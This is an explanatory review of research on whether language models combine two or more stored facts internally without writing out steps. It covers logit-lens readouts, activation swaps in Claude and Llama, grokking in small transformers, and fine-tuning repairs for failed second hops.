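In an early large test in 2024, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They ran these through LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and looked for signs of each hop separately, rather than checking whether the answers were right.

For the first hop, the researchers tested whether "the singer of 'Superstition'" makes the model represent Stevie Wonder. They applied the logit lens at the last word of that phrase and recorded the score of "Stevie". Then they changed the song to "Thriller" and checked whether the score fell. At the best layer, the original phrase produced the higher score on 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

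The second hop needed an intervention. The researchers nudged the activation $h$ in whatever direction raised the score of "Stevie" fastest:

$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha\,\nabla_h \log p(\text{Stevie} \mid h)$$

If the model uses Stevie Wonder to find his mother, this nudge should make its predictions more like those it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". A prompt counted as a success if the two sets of predictions began to move closer together as $\alpha$ rose from zero. A network with random weights succeeds half the time. The three LLaMA 2 models succeeded on 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts at their best layers. So a tenfold increase in size improved recall of the singer but not the use of that information.

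In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on up to 46% of prompts, against 25% by chance. This looks like evidence that the two hops work together. However, 71% of 64% is 45%, so two unrelated successes would coincide about as often. (The comparison is rough, because the best layers for the two tests were different.)

The second-hop evidence may be weak partly because of how the test works. The nudge follows the output matrix's direction for "Stevie", but the layers that look up his mother may respond to a different direction. The nudge also changes only one layer and uses only the first token of the name. For these reasons, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues suggest their results could be a lower bound.

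The first-hop test has the opposite problem. In the smallest model, its success rate peaked in the final layer, where the score is the probability that "Stevie" comes next. Nothing in the final layer at that position can reach the end of the prompt, so what the test detects there can't help the model find the mother.

The averages also combine very different results for different types of question. For questions about who is president of the country with a particular national anthem, both tests succeeded more than 80% of the time at the best layer in all three models.

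### Questions without shortcuts

None of this shows how often a model gets the right answer by combining facts. To measure that, Yang, Kassner and colleagues built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-hop questions designed to prevent shortcuts.

They chose facts that people rarely mention together, such as a person's year of birth and the winner of that year's Nobel Prize in Literature. They dropped questions where the subject's name gives away the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" gives away the United States. Then they searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora and removed every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document. This was an approximation, because they couldn't inspect the private training data of models like GPT-4o. They also searched for the pairs on Google, and the strong results on certain question types held under this stricter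 filter.

Further filters depend on the model. When a model answers correctly, the researchers ask again with key information missing, for example with "the person" in place of "Scarlett Johansson". If the model still gets it right, they discard the question as guessable. They also discard it if the model listed several possible answers or wrote down the bridge entity first. The score, called latent composability, is then

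$$\frac{\text{questions where the model gets both single facts and the two-hop answer right}}{\text{questions where it gets both single facts right}}$$

These last filters remove only correct answers. A model that could have guessed the answer but actually combined the facts gets no credit, so the score may be a little too low.

Among the 41 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did best, but their results depended almost entirely on the type of bridge entity. They scored 82.6% and 84.5% when it was a country, but only 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year. Yang, Kassner and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear together, or already combined, more often in the training data.

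The country result rests on only 166 questions, though, and 123 of those ask for a national anthem. Almost all the other questions in the dataset (6,975) have a year as the bridge, which is why the overall scores were only 8.4% and 7.6%. The same models would have scored much higher overall on a dataset with a larger share of country questions.

The average score was about three times as high on a matching set of unfiltered questions. GPT-4o reached 92.8% on SOCRATES when it could write out its steps, so the questions weren't especially hard in themselves.

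Two smaller experiments suggest that the correct answers involve the bridge entity. In Mistral 7B, an open model, the researchers could recover the bridge from the activations more often on country questions than on year questions. They also followed OLMo 7B, a model with fully public training data, through 557 saved stages of its training. It learned both single facts for 110 suitable questions, but answered the two-hop version correctly at any stage for only 13 of them. In 12 of those cases, it learned the single facts before the combined answer, although the subject and the answer never appeared together in its training data.

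### Replacing Texas

Correct answers to well-filtered questions are still only indirect evidence that a model works out the middle step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, made of 30 million sparse features, then used it to draw an attribution graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that runs directly from the Dallas features to the "Austin" features.

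The substitute only approximates the model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They suppressed features by forcing them to negative values, which is more drastic than removing them, but the effects were specific enough that general damage to the model seems an unlikely explanation.

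In the most direct test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". They made similar replacements with other places, and had to activate the new features more strongly when the place wasn't a U.S. state.

Dallas and Austin must appear together in many documents, so SOCRATES would have excluded this question. The model still used Texas. A model can therefore work out the middle step even when a shortcut is available, and the filtered scores probably miss some real two-step reasoning.

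The experiment shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can work this way, but not how often it does. It is a single example, and Lindsey and colleagues published cases where their method succeeded. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Replacing the spider

The spider-to-ant swap follows the same logic, but uses J-lens vectors instead of learned features. Gurnee and colleagues also ran similar swaps on 50 two-hop prompts. For each prompt, they picked a random replacement for the bridge entity from the same category, exchanged the two at every token position, and checked whether the right answer for the replacement became the model's top prediction. It did on 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5, and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The gap between Haiku and the others is eight prompts, so it may be partly chance.

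One objection to these results is that the vector for "ant" might include a little of "six", because the two words often appear together. The swap would then change the answer directly, without the model looking anything up.

To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers (8 for 6) and compared the depths at which the two kinds of swap took effect. If the ant vector worked only by bringing in "six", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, on prompts where the swap succeeded, the bridge swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This fits a process that identifies the animal first and then finds the number of legs. The ant vector could still contain a small amount of "six", but that wouldn't explain the difference in depth.

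The J-lens vectors are also only a small part of how the model represents a bridge entity. To see what the rest does, Gurnee and colleagues took the directions they had averaged from prompts with varied clues and split each into a part made of up to 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part explained only about 10–15% of each direction's variance.

They then swapped bridge entities on 90 prompts, using one part at a time. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer to the correct one for the new entity on 61% of prompts, about the same as swapping single J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, even though the remainder is much larger.

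Even that 28% depended mostly on J-space. The remainder can cause later layers to work out the new entity again and write it into J-space, where the model then uses it. When the researchers blocked this by holding the relevant J-space amounts at their original values throughout the run, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

The stronger effects of J-lens directions are not too surprising, since the method selects directions for their influence on whether the model outputs an entity's name. But here the directions for "France" or "China" changed answers to questions about those countries, which requires later layers to use them as the subject of the question.

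### Two intermediate results in one sum

Longer chains are easier to follow in arithmetic because every intermediate result has an exact value. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it answered 49 without writing any steps.

The J-lens showed no sign of 21, 42 or 49 in the first third of the network. All three then rose in the rankings together until about 71% of the way through, when 21 reached first place. 42 reached first place at about 79%, and 49 did so only in the last few layers. Activation patching showed that the same depths mattered for the answer, so the J-lens isn't the only evidence for this ordering.

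The model can do a calculation like this while writing about something else. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one.

Models don't always reach a correct sum through such an orderly process. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which models treated operations as if their order didn't matter, even when it did. This shortcut worked on problems with a fixed layout, but accuracy collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises. The sequence of readouts and the patching results make such a shortcut unlikely for the Opus prompt, but they come from one kind of expression and can't show how the model handles arithmetic in general.

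### When the answer becomes readable first

The sum and the Claude swaps are consistent with the model finding each result in a later layer than the one before. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found cases that don't fit this pattern. They tested two open models, GPT-J 6B (28 layers) and Llama 3 8B (32 layers), on questions with two, three and four hops. They kept only the questions where the model got both the full answer and each individual fact right.

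They used the same kind of readout as Biran and colleagues, at the last token of the question's subject and at the last token of the whole question, and noted the earliest layer at which it recovered each entity. These are the averages before any filtering of noisy outputs:

| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
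| GPT-J 6B | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J 6B | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer was readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity, a pattern Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. The pattern still appeared after they filtered out noisy outputs, and it became more common in individual questions as the number of hops grew.

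The averages show a weaker effect than the name suggests. The answer comes before the first bridge entity in only one row of the table. On three-hop questions, the answer came before the second bridge entity but not the first, and in GPT-J the gap was only 0.2 of a layer. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity came before the answer in both models, which is the usual order, and Liu and colleagues report no inversion there.

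They explain the inversion as "probabilistic recall and extraction". Early MLP layers recall many facts that might be relevant, including possible answers, and attention in later layers picks out the one needed to answer the question. On this account, the final answer can appear early because the words of the question suggest it, before the model has worked through the reasoning steps.

This seems plausible, and an answer that is readable at an early layer might be little more than a guess. If a long question ends by asking for someone's native language, "English" is a good guess whoever the person is. The correct answer would then be readable at layer 4 even though the model had hardly used the rest of the question.

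To test whether the early signal affects the answer, Liu and colleagues disturbed the activations at different positions and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the end of the question lowered the probability more than disturbing the subject did, especially on questions with more hops. In Llama 3, which shows the clearest inversion, it lowered the probability much less than disturbing the subject did, so the early signal had relatively little influence on the answer.

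### Does the order of readouts refute step-by-step use?

It refutes a strict version, in which no answer can be readable until the model has found every entity before it, but the model may still use the bridge entity to find the answer.

Suppose an early layer produces "eight" as a tentative answer from the words "number of legs". A later layer works out "spider", and a layer above that confirms the answer by looking up how many legs a spider has. A readout would find "eight" before "spider", even though the model used both. Replacing "spider" with "ant" partway through could change the answer to six, but the order of the readouts would not show that the answer depends on the middle step.

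The order also depends on what counts as readable. In the Opus sum, the three numbers rose together before they separated. They reached first place in a clear order, but a researcher who recorded when each number first entered the top thousand words might have found them almost tied or in the wrong order. Some entities are also harder to recover than others, so a bridge entity that becomes readable late may have been present for several layers already.

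A network can take steps in an unexpected order. Pan and colleagues describe a small transformer that finds paths through a tree by starting at the goal and moving up one level per layer. Someone who expected it to work forward from the start might conclude that it wasn't taking steps at all.

"Spider" can also appear before "eight" in a model that found "eight" by association, so this order doesn't show that the model used "spider" to reach the answer. Timing is useful in the Claude experiments because they swapped the bridge entity at different points and measured when the swap still affected the answer. The Llama 3 readouts show only when an entity becomes detectable.

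### A route with no visible middle step

Questions where the middle step never appears pose the stronger challenge to the simple picture. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models ten worked examples of a two-step task, followed by a new input. In one task, the examples paired English words with the Spanish for their opposites, so "bogus" should give "auténtico", by way of "authentic". The prompts never named the steps, to avoid pushing the model towards taking them.

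They analysed 12 tasks in Llama 3 3B, using only examples where the model got each step and the final answer right. They applied the logit lens to see how visible the middle step was. On the Spanish task, the English opposite appeared before the Spanish word in nearly every example. On another task, which gave a film's title and asked for the year its director was born, the lens almost never showed any sign of the director.

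Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first kind of processing compositional and the second direct. They found that 82% of examples fell clearly into one group or the other. The model was often right either way, and the visibility of the middle step correlated only weakly with accuracy across tasks ($r^2 = 0.22$).

That split is less striking than it sounds. The visibility score is one divided by the middle step's best rank in the vocabulary. An example counts as clearly compositional if that rank is first or second, and as clearly direct if it is eleventh or worse. Only ranks three to ten are in between, out of a vocabulary of many thousands of words, so most examples would probably fall into one of the two groups anyway.

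The link with the model's word vectors is more interesting. For each task, the researchers looked for a single vector $t$ that turns the input's vector into the answer's:

$$\text{vector(answer)} \approx \text{vector(input)} + t$$

The better this worked for a task, the less visible the middle step was ($r^2 = 0.65$), and four other models showed a similar relationship. This suggests that a model skips the middle step when a single simple operation can take it from the input to the answer. However, directors' birth years fall in a narrow range and their vectors may be much alike, so a fixed $t$ could get close to all of them without picking out the right year.

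The model may also have represented the director without the analysis detecting it. The logit lens can miss concepts in the middle layers, and the analysis covered only the first token of each name. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with another readout and again saw both kinds of processing, although the relationship with the word vectors was weaker ($r^2 = 0.30$).

They also tried activation patching. They took an activation from a run that was translating one word's opposite into German, choosing one where that opposite was highly visible, and put it into a run that was translating a different word's opposite into Spanish. The Spanish word for the first opposite became more likely. Copying the German answer couldn't have produced a Spanish word, so the activation must have contained the opposite itself, in a form the Spanish run could use. The German answer also became more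 likely, by a similar amount, so the activation carried more than the middle step.

Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of route in Claude. When they asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared in the J-lens. Swapping "big" for "long" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

The patching evidence was weaker on Khandelwal and Pavlick's other tasks. Patching had smaller effects on questions about companies, though the effects were larger where the middle step was visible. On arithmetic, it mainly carried over the other run's final answer. So there is good evidence that the model uses the middle step when it finds the Spanish for a word's opposite. For the director's birth year, the evidence for a direct route is mostly that researchers did not find the director represented in the model.

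In work cited by Liu and colleagues, models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed their knowledge of the first hop. This is further evidence for direct routes, since a model that always needed the bridge entity should have failed on those questions.

### The swaps that failed

In Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, the swap failed on 15 of the 50 prompts. Some of these failures could have happened because the model answered without using the middle step. For example, if a model links webs directly to eight, changing the spider to an ant would not change its answer.

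But the swap could also fail in a model that does use "spider" as its middle step, if the J-lens vector is a poor match for the direction the model uses. The model might also know the replacement animal's leg count less well than the spider's.

One possible cause is that a single J-lens vector describes an entity too crudely, but the combinations of up to 25 vectors did no better than single ones on the 90 prompts. The missing part of the description could still lie outside J-space, or the model might not have been using the entity on those prompts.

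In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept across many different questions. The swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens. Two explanations fit this result equally well. The model may represent the concept weakly because it reaches the answer by a direct route that doesn't use it, or the concept's J-lens vector may point in slightly the wrong direction, which would make even a strongly represented concept look weak. Gurnee and colleagues leave both explanations open for small numbers, where swaps often failed.

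Nanda and his collaborators found that bridge swaps had weaker effects in Qwen, but this doesn't resolve the question either. Qwen may rely more than Claude does on direct routes that skip the middle step, or their J-lens may have found worse vectors for that step.

The Dallas graph suggests another possibility, that both routes run at once. A swap would then succeed only when the altered two-step route outweighs the shortcut. So the model might work out the middle step on nearly all questions, even if swaps succeed on only 70% of them.

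## Why can a model know two facts and still fail to combine them?

A model can complete "The performer of Imagine is" with "John Lennon" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with "Yoko Ono", and still get "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" wrong. It has both facts, so something must go wrong between the first lookup and the second. One proposed cause is that the model may identify John Lennon so late that the layers able to look up his spouse have already run. Another is that the later layers may never have learned during training to do a second lookup for these particular facts.

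### A bridge that arrives too late

Biran and colleagues collected between 202 and 595 failures of this kind from each of six models. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 11.9 on average when the model failed, and at layer 8.9 when it succeeded. That fits the depth explanation, but the pattern was weaker in the other models, and in two of the six, the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier in the failures.

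They tested the explanation more directly with a method called back-patching. Suppose "John Lennon" first appears in the vector for the word "Imagine" at layer 12. The researchers save that vector, run the same prompt again, replace the layer-6 vector at the same word with the saved one, and let the run continue. Layers 7 to 12 can then process a vector that already contains "John Lennon", even though no new information has entered the network.

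Patching at the end of the first hop's description corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model. Patching at the last token of the prompt corrected between 36% and 62%.

These figures are best-case because Biran and colleagues tried every combination of a later source layer and an earlier target layer, and counted a question as corrected if any of them produced the right answer. A 32-layer model allows nearly 500 combinations per question, so some corrections could be due to luck, especially when the answer comes from a small set such as countries. Choosing the layers on one set of questions and testing them on another would give a fairer estimate. The researchers leave that to future work and say that back-patching isn't yet a practical way to answer questions.

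*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) has cleaner evidence that timing matters. Shi gave models questions containing a description such as "the country of citizenship of" a named person. At the end of the description, Shi replaced the activation with one the model had produced while reading the country's name in "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the replacement worked when made at a layer from 2 to 10. Across this model and Qwen3 8B, it raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, not far below the 22–34% that the models reached when the question named the country. Replacements at late layers failed. So a bridge can arrive too late to be useful, although this doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary failures.

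### Teaching a model two new facts

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) argues that depth is not the whole explanation. To combine two facts, a model needs the first to be stored in an earlier layer than the second. If training scattered facts evenly across the layers, a random pair would be in that order about half the time, so the model should combine about half of its pairs correctly. The measured rate was far lower.

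In one study, researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. One training document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and a separate one that Hay comes from a city called Showing. The dataset had 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, training also included a two-hop question, which requires both facts, and its answer, to encourage the models to learn to combine facts. The test used the other 243 pairs. The models recalled the single facts and answered the two-hop questions well when they wrote out their steps, but without written steps their accuracy was no better than chance.

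Next, the researchers forced the facts into the right order by teaching Llama 3 8B the first facts through changes to layers 0 to 12 only, and the second facts through changes to layers 12 to 24 only. Two-hop performance stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model somewhat worse at single facts, so the test was imperfect, but correct ordering should have helped much more if order were the main problem.

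They also tried rewarding the model during training for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the chains it trained on, but not for new ones.

The same model did better in easier conditions. When both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document, its two-hop accuracy rose above chance, though it may have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing without using the bridge. It also answered some questions correctly when the prompt contained both facts, along with the facts from ten irrelevant chains. In that case, attention can copy the relevant facts from the prompt, and the MLP blocks don't have to recall anything.

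The most informative condition paired an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 datasets of this kind, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with about 65% of the second-hop questions asked on their own. The training data could not have contained a shortcut from the fictional person to Scala's creator, so the correct two-hop answers are strong evidence of real two-step reasoning.

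The result is also puzzling because, if fine-tuning stores facts in a form that the model can't combine, one fine-tuned fact should be enough to make the model fail to combine two facts. Balesni and colleagues call the result surprising but don't explain it. Experiments on much smaller models, taken together, suggest an explanation.

### Composition fails where comparison succeeds

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on a made-up world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 facts, each linking it to another entity, and every entity and relation was a single token. A two-hop training example gave an entity and two relations, and the model had to produce the entity reached by following the two relations in order.

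The researchers split the 40,000 facts into two groups. About 95% were practised facts, which appeared both on their own and inside two-hop training examples. The rest were isolated facts, which appeared only on their own.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted its training data almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new combinations of practised facts had never exceeded 9.2%. With roughly 50 times as much training, its accuracy on those combinations approached 100%. Improvement this long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking. Its accuracy on combinations of isolated facts never improved, even after 2 million steps.

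The delay probably happens because memorising is quick to learn but requires storing more. One setup had 273,600 two-hop training examples and 40,000 single facts, so a model that memorised everything would store 313,600 items. A model that works in two steps would store at most 80,000, with one copy of the single facts in its lower layers for the first hop and up to one more in its upper layers for the second. Weight decay, a standard part of training that penalises large weights, gradually favours the more compact solution. Wang and colleagues found that grokking came sooner when there were more two-hop examples per fact, but a bigger dataset with the same ratio made no difference.

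The two copies also explain why models fail to combine isolated facts. If a fact never appears as the second hop in training, nothing requires the upper layers to store it. The model keeps it only in the lower layers, which have already run by the time the second lookup begins.

Comparison tasks test this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained another model to say which of two entities had the higher value on some attribute, such as age. This also requires two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers can do both at once and the upper layers can compare the results. One copy of each fact is enough. As the explanation predicts, this model learned to compare entities using isolated facts as well as practised ones. The difficulty therefore comes from one lookup depending on the result of the other, rather than from combining two facts in itself.

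### One chain through four tests

Wang and colleagues tested combinations of two isolated facts, so their results don't show whether the first hop or the second causes the failure. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* separates the two possibilities, using an almost identical 8-layer model and dataset.

For example, a model might learn that Mira's teacher is Tom and that Tom's birthplace is Oslo. Given the tokens for Mira, teacher and birthplace, it should answer Oslo. In all four tests, the model learns both facts separately but never sees this combination in training. The tests differ in whether each fact was practised, meaning that it appeared in other combinations during training. Training might include a question about the employer of Mira's teacher to practise the first fact, or the birthplace of Leo's brother, who is also Tom, to practise the second. Each test is labelled with two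 letters, one for each fact in order. I (in-distribution) means the fact was practised, and O (out-of-distribution) means it was seen only on its own.

| Test | "Mira's teacher is Tom" | "Tom's birthplace is Oslo" | Accuracy after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Practised | Practised | About 100% |
| OI | Isolated | Practised | Over 80% |
| IO | Practised | Isolated | Close to zero |
| OO | Isolated | Isolated | Close to zero |

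Only the second column of facts affects whether the model eventually succeeds. The first affects only how long this takes and how accurate the model becomes. OI improves later than II and remains less accurate.

This also suggests that the real fact in Balesni and colleagues' experiments helps because it comes second in the chain. Their chains of two invented facts correspond to OO, because neither fact in a test chain had appeared in a combination. Their chains with one real fact resemble OI, because the new fact comes first and pretraining has probably given the model practice at using facts about Scala as a second hop.

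Balesni and colleagues' models may also have had too little practice to learn the general skill. In the chains that included two-hop questions, their training data contained one two-hop fact for every two single facts, whereas the small models' training data contained about seven two-hop examples per practised fact. The researchers acknowledge that their ratio may have put too little pressure on the models to learn two-step reasoning.

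### What the upper layers learn

The first hop succeeds on unfamiliar combinations because the model comes to represent Tom the same way whichever fact led to him. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested this at layer 5, where the bridge entity is clearly readable and the second lookup is about to begin.

In the toy example, they would run the model on the question about Leo's brother's birthplace and replace the layer-5 activation at "brother" with the one the model produces at "teacher" when it processes "Mira's teacher". Both activations should represent Tom. If the model still answers Oslo, the two representations are interchangeable. They also replaced the activation at the second relation with one from a question that had a different answer, so that it couldn't already encode the original answer, "Oslo" in this example.

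Early in training, these swaps mostly failed. Swaps using practised facts began to work at about the same time as the model improved on II, and swaps using isolated facts began to work later, as it improved on OI. This timing doesn't prove that one change caused the other, but the model could hardly succeed on OI if its upper layers couldn't use the representation of Tom that came from an isolated fact.

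In the remaining case, IO, the model represents Tom correctly but still can't find Oslo. The researchers attribute this to how the model learns "Tom's birthplace is Oslo" as a standalone fact. The lower layers look up Oslo before layer 5, so training only teaches the upper layers to convert a representation of Oslo into the right output token, not to find Tom's birthplace from a representation of Tom.

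If so, a simple operation should be enough to replace the upper layers on single facts. The researchers looked for one matrix $W$ that would predict the final activation at the relation from the layer-5 activation at the same position:

$$h_{\text{final}} \approx W\,h_5$$

This worked almost perfectly for single facts on examples not used to fit the matrix. It worked much less well for two-hop questions, as one would expect if the upper layers still had to bring in Tom from an earlier position.

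An intervention is more convincing than a good linear fit, which doesn't prove that the upper layers do nothing else. The researchers blocked attention in layers 6 to 8 from the relation to the entity before it, which barely affected recall of single facts. On two-hop questions, blocking attention from the second relation to the first reduced accuracy almost to zero. The upper layers therefore do a lookup on two-hop questions that they don't do on single facts.

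The best evidence comes from giving the upper layers the training they lacked. The researchers took layer-5 representations of Tom and "birthplace", fed them directly into layer 6, and trained the upper layers to answer Oslo. They did this for all the isolated facts, without showing the model any of the two-hop test questions. Accuracy on IO and OO rose substantially. The model had already learned the facts and could already represent the bridge, so the upper layers' lack of this training seems to have been the main cause of the failure.

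### Repairing the second hop by sharing weights

Giving the lower and upper four layers the same weights is simpler than giving the upper layers extra training. The network then runs the same four layers twice, so a fact it learns to look up on the first pass, such as "Tom's birthplace is Oslo", can also be looked up on the second. Wang and colleagues had already found that a form of weight sharing made models better at combining isolated facts.

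The representation of Tom that the first pass produces must still resemble the input representation of the word "Tom" closely enough. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, to compare the layer-5 representation of the bridge entity with the layer-1 representation of its name. The similarity was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the model with shared weights. Training on both passes appears to have given the two representations a common format.

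The researchers repeated the experiment with an architecture based on Llama, and with English text built from facts in Wikidata, a public database. These are the accuracies with shared weights:

| Model and data | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama style, symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2 style, Wikidata text | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
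| Llama style, Wikidata text | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The repair works in every row, though less completely on OO, where the model has no practice with either fact in a combination.

Another attempted repair shows how much the common format matters. The researchers kept separate weights and trained the upper layers on the input vectors for words like "Tom" and "birthplace" instead of layer-5 representations. IO accuracy rose to nearly 100%, but OI fell from over 80% to about 6%, and OO reached only about 4%. The researchers suggest that the new training interfered with what the upper layers had already learned. It seems likely that only bridges from practised facts had adapted to the new format.

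### Do larger models fail for the same reason?

Unlike commercial language models, the small models have only eight layers, use one token for every entity, and train on data in which the researchers decide exactly which facts appear together. Real training text has no clean division between practised and isolated facts, and it mentions the same entity in many different sentences. The small-model results therefore suggest what to look for in large models, but they can't show how common each cause is there.

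Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, used training text somewhat closer to ordinary language. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, gave each person a friend and an enemy, and trained GPT-2 and Llama-style models on them from scratch. The training data contained single facts about everyone. It also contained combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend, for everyone except a held-out group.

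One Llama-style model correctly answered 99% of single-fact questions about people in the held-out group but only 1% of two-hop questions about them, compared with 77% of two-hop questions about people in the first group. Two-hop accuracy for the held-out group was 1–2% with every type of combined training text the researchers tried. Larger versions of GPT-2, up to 774 million parameters, also scored about 1% on held-out people.

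This matches the OO result, but it doesn't test OI or IO, because friends and enemies always belonged to the same group. The 77% could also come from direct associations between a person and their friend's birthday, as Karmim and colleagues acknowledge.

Their results also depended on how training presented the combinations. When the only combined sentences were ones that named the friend, two-hop accuracy was about 2%, even for the first group. Sentences that left out the friend's name helped much more. Ordinary writing often names the middle step, so it may give a model less useful practice than the number of related facts would suggest. Pan and colleagues also describe work that found that natural text contains too few combined facts to trigger grokking, and that adding synthetic ones could make up for the shortage.

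Shi fine-tuned pretrained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on altered facts, such as a person now being a citizen of Japan, then asked for the head of state of that person's country. This is closest to OI, since the new fact is the first hop and the model already knows who leads Japan. The three smaller models, from the Qwen and Llama families, could repeat the new fact almost every time but answered only 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. With the original facts, they had answered 51–54% of such questions correctly.

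The second lookup still worked in these models. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, Shi replaced the activation at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of [person]" with the model's own representation of Japan. In Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy rose from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the representation of the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. Fine-tuning had taught the model to output the word "Japan" without making the phrase represent Japan in the layers the second lookup reads from.

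Balesni and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation. When a model trains on single facts, the bridge entity is an output, but in a two-hop question it has to serve as the input to another lookup. A representation suited to one role may not suit the other.

Shi's repair adds a term to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

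Here $h_t(d)$ is the activation at the end of the description at layer $t$, and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's activation at that layer when it processes the new entity's name. The term is zero when the two match. Training with this term and another that protects related facts raised accuracy from 30% to 62–71% in the three smaller models. On Balesni and colleagues' questions about fictional people and real entities, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the questions named the real entity.

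Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of target. It was only 22–23% when Shi instead pulled the description towards the vector that makes the model output the entity's name, and 25–27% with the vector for the name as an input word. Balesni and colleagues had used both kinds of target when they tried to make the model represent the bridge, which may partly explain why those attempts failed.

These questions all rely on a second fact from pretraining, so they don't justify Shi's broad conclusion that the models' reasoning is intact and only the writing of facts is at fault. Shi also tested AlphaEdit, an editing method that writes a new fact into the early MLP layers. The edited models answered 46–53% of questions when the new fact was the first hop, but only 2–12% when it was the second. The results from the small models would lead us to expect this, since a model can no longer access a fact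 in its early layers when it reaches the second hop.

Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning, which changes every layer, scored 81–89% on questions where the new fact came second. This may not be a true counterexample, because the model may have only learned to say the answer word. Its training repeated a few sentences many times, and all of them ended in that word. On questions where the new fact came first, 25–56% of the wrong answers were the newly taught word itself, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state.

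Missing copies of facts can't explain every failure. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put all the information in the prompt, so the models didn't need a second copy of any fact in their upper layers. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three more each linked another person to one of them by saying the two were born in the same year, and the question asked for the birth year of one of the linked people. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of general text, answered correctly about 50% of the time, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. These models apparently hadn't learned to follow the link reliably.

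The most recent commercial models tested do much better on facts from pretraining. *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-Hop and 3-Hop Latent No-CoT Reasoning*, a LessWrong post, tested models on questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required them to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's 2025 model, got 60% of two-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so newer models aren't always better at this task.

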